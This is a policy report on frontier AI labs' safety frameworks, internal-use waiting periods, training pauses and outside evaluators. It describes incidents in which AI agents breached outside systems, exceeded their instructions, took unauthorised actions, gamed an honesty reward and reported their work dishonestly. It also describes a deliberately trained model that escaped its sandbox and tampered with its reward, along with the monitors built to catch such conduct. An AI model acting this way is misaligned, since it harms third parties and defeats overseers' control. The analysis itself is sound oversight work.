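| Can a careless rival loosen a safeguard? | Yes, in the same area of capability | Not the company's own plans, but it can help justify proceeding without the industry-wide measures | Yes, for misuse and for security against theft |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if the argument plays a major role | Internal governance body |
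| What must the lab publish? | The change, and support for its claim to be safer than the rival | How it compares with rivals, how this affected the decision, the benefits of proceeding, and its efforts to promote regulation | Nothing specific to rivals |
| Has the lab used it? | No announced use | Anthropic wrote in July that the situation had not arisen | Unknown |

### One careless rival, two frameworks

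In one hypothetical case, a lab's new model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the filter that should block such requests needs six more weeks of work. A rival then releases a comparable model with no filter.

If the lab is OpenAI, it first has to confirm that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems and lacks protection, then judge whether releasing its own model with the unfinished filter would meaningfully increase the overall risk. If anyone can download the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that would-be attackers already have what they need. The argument is weaker if the rival serves only a few hundred vetted customers. OpenAI also has to be safer than the rival, but this adds little here because almost any filter is better than none. OpenAI could announce the change and release its model six weeks early. If the rival later added a good filter, OpenAI would have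 to improve its own to remain safer.

If the lab is Anthropic, it should wait, because its plan for this threat is to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters, whatever other companies do. To release the model early, it would have to change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, but the board must approve it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

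Anthropic could, however, proceed alongside the careless rival if the model can automate AI research and the missing safeguard is protection against theft by a foreign government. Anthropic recommends such protection for the whole industry but does not promise to have it before going ahead. If the rival's conduct played a major role in the decision, the board and the trust would have to approve the risk report, which would have to explain the comparison with the rival.

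### When faster progress tightens the rules

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that a model doesn't reach a critical level unnoticed between tests. If progress becomes too fast for the existing margin between the two, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. Suppose scores on a dangerous skill rise by two points a month and a lab tests every three months. The alert threshold must then be at least six points below the critical level. If scores start rising twice as fast, the lab needs a margin of 12 points or a test every six weeks.

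In October 2024, however, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because it had found that the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, or the rate it would expect without such help, if that is higher. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an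 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If both companies measured from that baseline, Anthropic's rule would apply once a generation took ten weeks. Google's comparable threshold requires progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, but Google doesn't specify a number.

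In July, Anthropic changed what would count as crossing its threshold. If progress is steady or slowing, the company will not consider the threshold crossed, even if it estimates that progress would be far slower without AI. The company reasons that other obstacles may keep offsetting the help from AI. The rule therefore addresses the danger of runaway acceleration, but a lab could automate much of its research without crossing the threshold if its overall pace stayed the same.

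On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not base this on any speed-up observed from its current models, although METR had just estimated that one was under way. Acting on a forecast lets the company respond without waiting for proof, which could arrive after the danger. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a past rate.

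Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. At this level, its plans include pursuing ambitious security research, keeping complete logs of critical development work and using AI to search them for problems, and regularly testing its models' behaviour. OpenAI's rule would apply later but is stricter as written, because it would require the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

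### OpenAI's unfinished revision

On 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach and the first warnings about Astra, OpenAI announced that it had slowed some training and would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect what future models could do. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the urgency came partly from the need to prepare for similar advances outside the company.

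OpenAI has since published parts of its new approach. In September, it issued guidelines on safety documents for training runs while still working on a framework to codify such practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, behavioural tests and close monitoring before and during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December, so the April 2025 competitor clause still stands.

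It is also unclear who would do the work under a new framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Should a safety promise depend on rivals?

The argument for competitor clauses is strongest when the danger comes from users. A terrorist refused by one model can try another, so a careful lab that waits six weeks may lose customers and protect hardly anyone. It may also lose money and influence that it could have used for safety research. Google points out that some protections benefit society only if every relevant company adopts them.

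The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If two labs each use a model with an independent 1% chance of carrying out serious sabotage, the chance of at least one such act is about 2%, and either lab could roughly halve it by making its own model safe. Consistent with this, Google's framework lists rivals' weaker safeguards as a factor for misuse but not for the risks of AI that automates research, although its rule on matching rivals' security covers both. OpenAI's clause covers all the company's main risk areas, so only the condition about overall risk would stop the company from using the clause when the danger comes from the model itself.

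Critics also object that these clauses release a lab from its promise just when the temptation to break it is greatest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He still prefers this to breaking a promise silently or changing the policy quietly just before a release.

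A clause like OpenAI's limits how far standards can fall, but the limit depends on the least careful lab. Suppose several labs have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a careless competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 4. Each of the others may drop to 5 if it judges that this adds little risk. If the competitor then drops to 1, they may drop to 2. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so it lapses if even one is careless.

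Labs may also misjudge each other's safeguards, which are often secret, and a company eager to launch has reason to assume a rival's are weak. If OpenAI uses its clause, the rival will learn of it and can dispute the facts, but under Google's framework the rival might never find out.

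## Why labs use new models internally first

A lab's own researchers are usually the first to use a new model for real work. AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Fudan University cites Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026. A better model can therefore speed up work on its successor as soon as staff get access. Customer use brings in revenue but does much less to speed up that work.

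Internal use is also easier to start. A public model needs filters that stop criminals from misusing it, while a lab knows its own employees and can monitor what they do. Anthropic, for example, has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, but it requires only a 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research. Keeping a model internal also hides its abilities from rivals.

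Early internal use can also make a model safer. Staff may find faults before the public does, and safety researchers get a stronger tool. But Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, which would make tampering harder to rule out.

### What a wait costs: an illustration

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a lab has just finished a model, and its successor needs 180 days of research at the speed the old model allows. The new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If researchers use it at once, they finish in 120 days. If they have to wait w days, they carry on with the old model in the meantime, so the total is

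w + (180 − w)/1.5 = 120 + w/3

| Wait before using the new model | Days until the successor | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 | None |
| 14 days | 125 | 5 days |
| 60 days | 140 | 20 days |
| 90 days | 150 | 30 days |

Each week a lab waits to use a new model internally delays the model's successor by 2.3 days. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the delay would be 4.7 days. A lab therefore gains the most by skipping the wait when a model is much better than the last one, which is also when the model probably most needs testing.

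The speed-up in this example compares the new model with the old one, not with research done without AI. If the old model already made research 1.4 times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it 1.5 times as fast, switching adds only 7%, and a 14-day wait sets the lab's research back by less than a day. The lab then loses little by waiting, but the rest of the world also gains very little time.

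### Harm before a release decision

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, acting outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

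At least one of the models was unreleased, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Even a careful review just before public release would have come too late to prevent the harm. OpenAI cited the incident when it promised stronger monitoring and containment "across all stages of the training process", and it paused some training while it worked on them.

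### Which checks apply before internal use

The three largest labs all have some rules for internal use, but most of their protections against misuse apply only when outsiders get access.

| Lab | Before or during internal use | For public release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Protection against theft at the High threshold; safeguards during development at the Critical threshold | Safeguards against misuse at the High threshold |
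| Anthropic | Approval by the Responsible Scaling Officer; 14-day wait before capabilities research | Public risk analysis at release if the model is significantly more capable |
| Google | Safety case for large internal deployments at critical levels for AI research | Launch Review approval; safety case at critical levels for misuse |

In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

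OpenAI's rules for internal use are weakest for the ability that makes such use most attractive, which is speeding up AI research. According to AI Lab Watch, a model rated High for this ability requires only security controls, which protect it from theft but don't limit what OpenAI's staff do with it. A High rating for cybersecurity probably also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour during large-scale internal use.

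Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the risks are significantly greater. If it determines this on the day training ends, the 14-day wait leaves 16 days in which the model could help with capabilities research before the public sees the analysis, and a later determination would leave more. At a minimum, the company must treat any model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" as risky enough to cover in its regular risk reports, which appear every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it made any such decision since the last one and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

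Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products, so a malicious employee could do more damage with them. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that all frontier labs adopt controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has covered internal use since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also explain how they review those risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of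 catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The law does not require anyone outside the lab to approve internal use. A lab does not have to publish its report on a new model until it makes the model available to others, and the summaries it sends to the state are exempt from public records requests. If a lab begins using a model the day after it sends a summary, the model could work on its successor for almost three months before the next summary is due.

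SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside the definition.

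The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. But they don't have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model until they are ready to put it on the market. A lab could therefore use a model internally for months before reporting fully on it, and the rules may not cover a model it never intends to sell.

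OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both regimes, covers models that the company deploys externally and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. This seems narrower than SB 53, which names evading oversight as just one example of the internal risks a lab must manage.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on improving future models' capabilities. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The rule doesn't cover other internal work, such as drafting contracts. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

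Amodei fears a loop in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Labs have also used AI for years in routine tasks such as filtering data, so banning all AI help with research would stop a lot of harmless work. A waiting period instead limits how soon each new model can help with research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Amodei calls it "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. It fits Amodei's broader case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

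If a lab must wait before using each new model to help build the next, the length of the wait limits how many generations it can build in a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. OpenAI's example of a Critical rate of progress is a new generation every four weeks, or 13 a year, which would be possible with a 14-day wait but not with a 60-day one.

The Hugging Face breach shows a gap in this protection because it happened during testing, which Anthropic's wait allows from the first day. Labs therefore also need secure places to test their models.

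### The proposal for 60 to 90 days

Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. It would apply to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. He also wants companies to assess a new model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and he would let the government block internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.

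BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competition with other labs, and competition probably explains more of it. According to Parekh, Amodei has pointed out that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the illustration above, a lab that was alone in waiting 90 days would lose 30 days to its rivals with each new model, compared with about five days for a 14-day wait. A law would impose the same wait on every American lab, but not on Chinese ones.

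The case for investor pressure is less clear. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a 90-day wait, especially since the company announced several other measures in the same essay.

Both waits depend on how the lab classifies its work. For instance, better software for running experiments can help both safety and capabilities researchers. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the blogger annawang (2026) proposes a stricter wait that would ban all internal use except safety testing, at first for 10 days and possibly later for up to 90. The wait would start when the lab sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so the lab could not backdate the start or swap in another version. The lab could keep training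 the model during the wait, because annawang argues that banning this too would encourage labs to submit fewer versions for testing.

### Is 14 days enough to matter?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI is six generations from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if progress stopped completely during each wait, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days, and he suspects the real number of generations is lower. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

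Forecasters at the AI Futures Project take a more favourable view. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the method. Gould and Bostock used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The estimates in the table are uncertain and assume labs keep applying the rule as AI becomes more capable.

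| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays from a 14-day wait are all shorter than Häggström's 84 days, mainly because he generously assumed that research would stop during each wait. Gould and Bostock point out that in practice it continues with a model that is only slightly behind. The two sides therefore disagree less about how long the delay would be than about whether a few weeks are worth having. Lifland also wants longer waits, and believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

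Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

A short wait could be useful if it gave testers time to find a dangerous fault before the model began work on its successor. But 14 days is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU code lists as appropriate for most evaluations. And annawang warns that some faults may take even longer to appear, such as when many copies of a model work together or when one copy works on a long task.

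## When fast progress delays or limits a release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back a model or stopped some training several times that year, mostly because their safeguards weren't ready for what their models could do.

Such delays predate the current race. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. Two computer scientists had already published their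 own copy of the full model in August, so withholding the original until November achieved little. Anthropic later held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe, as Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Delayed training and delayed release

A lab that delays a release already has the model, and its own staff may go on using it. The delay therefore protects the public from misuse but does little to slow AI research. Delaying training slows research somewhat because the lab gets its next model later, though customers notice nothing at first. It does nothing about models already on sale.

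Journalists often confuse delays in releasing a model with delays in developing it. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes a delay in training a model that did not yet exist. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) covers both extra tests before any release and a slowdown in the model's development. OpenAI's own announcement mentioned no release date.

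| Case in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | Use by Anthropic and selected organisations | Until Anthropic had a version with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; no end date for the largest run |
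| Anthropic, August | Cyber tests of unreleased models; riskier parts of reinforcement learning | Other training | "Several weeks", longer for some parts |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training of the latest models | Sale of existing models | No end date given |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | A release planned for October | Sale of the GPT-6 models | OpenAI had a later version out by mid-November |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for the next model | Smaller-scale research; sale of existing models | At least six weeks, to January |

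### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A criminal with the same model could have searched for such flaws to exploit them.

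Anthropic instead gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of its models. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and this belief in rapid progress was a reason both to withhold the model from the public and to get it to defenders quickly.

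The head start probably lasted only months. By November, Epoch AI had described an open-weight model that could build attacks on Firefox from recent security fixes, although that is easier than finding unknown flaws. Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards, on general sale by the end of August, while its partners used Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards.

Fast progress also slowed work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February, after staff noticed the model writing notes to an imagined reviewer and piling up disclaimers to win a reward for honesty. By spring, the company was producing training environments, the tasks in which a model earns rewards, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about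 a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This slowdown is fairly good evidence of restraint, because Anthropic seems to have publicised it only in August. But the company also had a commercial reason to slow down, because it had concluded that Mythos was valuable enough for well-equipped attackers to try to steal.

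### OpenAI's two-week pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Each kind of work could resume once it met new security rules. On 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra's cyberattack ability, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

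OpenAI cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as a reason for stronger safeguards, along with the incident and the evidence about Astra. However, it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, though the pause partly fulfilled a written promise, the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models.

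During the pause, engineers attacked their own research environments to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring of models in training. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

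OpenAI did not describe any test that the new safeguards had to pass before training resumed. On 18 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. A significant amount of work on Astra was also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first. None of this delayed the release for long, and OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale 16 days later.

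### Anthropic's pause

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, and this pause was probably under way when the Axios report appeared.

The pause followed two sets of incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Five days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's own tests. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its internal ones, and paused the riskier training environments.

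It used the time to build a classifier, a program that detects when a model is trying to escape from a test, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems and wrote rules for its testing partners. Under these rules, partners should normally cut the test off from the internet, have the model try to break out under supervision first, and make sure the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for ways around it.

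Anthropic's researchers also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, to see what happens without such care. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's public models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. These results support the decision to pause only the flawed environments and continue the rest of the training, though Anthropic does not think cheating was the only cause of the incidents.

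Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August with a version of the new classifier. Some environments stayed off until a person could review them or an updated classifier was ready.

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Agents had found developer keys for the Department of Education's data and reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, but they do not appear to have exposed anything secret. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack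 into the Education Department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but gave no date for resuming. It expected to need more pauses as AI develops. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so training had presumably resumed by then, unless OpenAI had finished most of that model before the pause.

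Three days after the pause began, OpenAI said it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to power ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor on two tests: staying within its authorised task and honestly reporting what it had done.

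When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the Associated Press called it a delay and the Wall Street Journal called it a cancellation. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it, customers got an upgrade perhaps a month late. OpenAI's other releases continued. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before.

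GPT-6.1 Astra is still the best example in 2026 of safety tests stopping a release. OpenAI had a release date and a more capable product, but it held the model back and cited a specific test result, although the test was its own.

### Anthropic's six-week training delay

Amodei's November announcement differed from the summer's pauses because no accident prompted it. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve its alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect models already on sale.

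Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Nolan, it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, and the earlier moves have no end date. These transfers could matter more than the delay because they will continue after training starts.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are so close together. But Lifland reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

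The group uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much a policy would delay milestones such as the full automation of AI research. The model's results vary widely with its assumptions, so the group reports the median. In this case, it modeled a six-week delay to one pretraining run while research and development continued. Lifland thinks the result is slightly too low.

The simple formula for the cost of waiting to use a new model internally also shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days, though it is not the group's own method. If the next model would make research s times as fast as the current one does, and it arrives 42 days late, the lab falls behind by

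42 × (1 − 1/s) days.

A model that makes research 5% faster leads to a loss of two days, one that makes it 8% faster to a loss of about three days, and one that makes it 50% faster to a loss of 14 days. The forecasters' estimate is therefore consistent with a next model that helps researchers only slightly more than existing ones do. A larger improvement would make the delay more valuable.

Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. A six-week delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over a rival but hardly change when the first dangerous model arrives, especially if the rival builds it.

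### What changed Amodei's mind

In June, Anthropic had said only that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or halt it for a while (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September, Amodei explains why he thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023. He did not see what researchers would do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, models were misbehaving in ways researchers could learn from.

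Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It had done little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought every lab should behave as if the incident had happened to it, because other labs, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but milder incidents.

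This argument for a slowdown depends on models both improving quickly and misbehaving. If they behaved well, there would be less to fix during a slowdown, and if they improved slowly, safety research might keep up without one.

Under Amodei's proposal, which he calls "pacing," developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He says this does not mean halting training. He set out three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' support, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

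The second essay, in November, turned to legislation. Amodei's five principles for a law are:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
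4. A much more capable model has to go through the 60-to-90-day wait before it can help improve its successors.
5. The government slows development by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lifland supports the first three principles, but instead of the fifth he prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research. He expects disputes over which models to block because the science of risk assessment is still weak, but he would rather have a government make that decision than the companies.

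Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about whether to pause AI research. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

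Amodei also defends Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier as part of what he calls a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the recruiting effect is real, but thinks even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate" and too small a benefit to justify a faster race.

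### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but for another organisation. Unlike ordinary outside testers, they can watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also says that no standards exist yet for what the evaluators may see or how they should report it. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment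 and internal tools, but it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, and some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with banking is weakest on this last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

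METR's November assessment supports both sides. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing faster than the company had told the public in August, so METR's staff were willing to embarrass the company. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative. Embedded evaluators can evidently reveal new facts, though they cannot yet stop a training run.

### Restraint, marketing or self-interest

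OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's August pause all followed accidents. They show that the companies will stop some work after something goes wrong, which is a lower standard than stopping beforehand. Mythos Preview and the November delay are better evidence of foresight, but outsiders cannot easily tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks refining them. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a public lie. That makes a lie unlikely, but a company could still truthfully announce a delay that barely disrupts its plans. METR's team could check for this by comparing the original training schedule with the new one, if Anthropic let it publish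 the result.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers.

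Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day it announced the November delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt secure in its lead, or thought it made an expensive accident less likely. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend, which Anthropic had not confirmed, of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. The rise makes it harder to call the delay a financial sacrifice, but it does not show that Anthropic acted for the sake of its share price.

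There is also some evidence against the idea that warnings are good marketing. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), though another investor considered the warnings credible. The company has not won over its safety critics either. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe lab.

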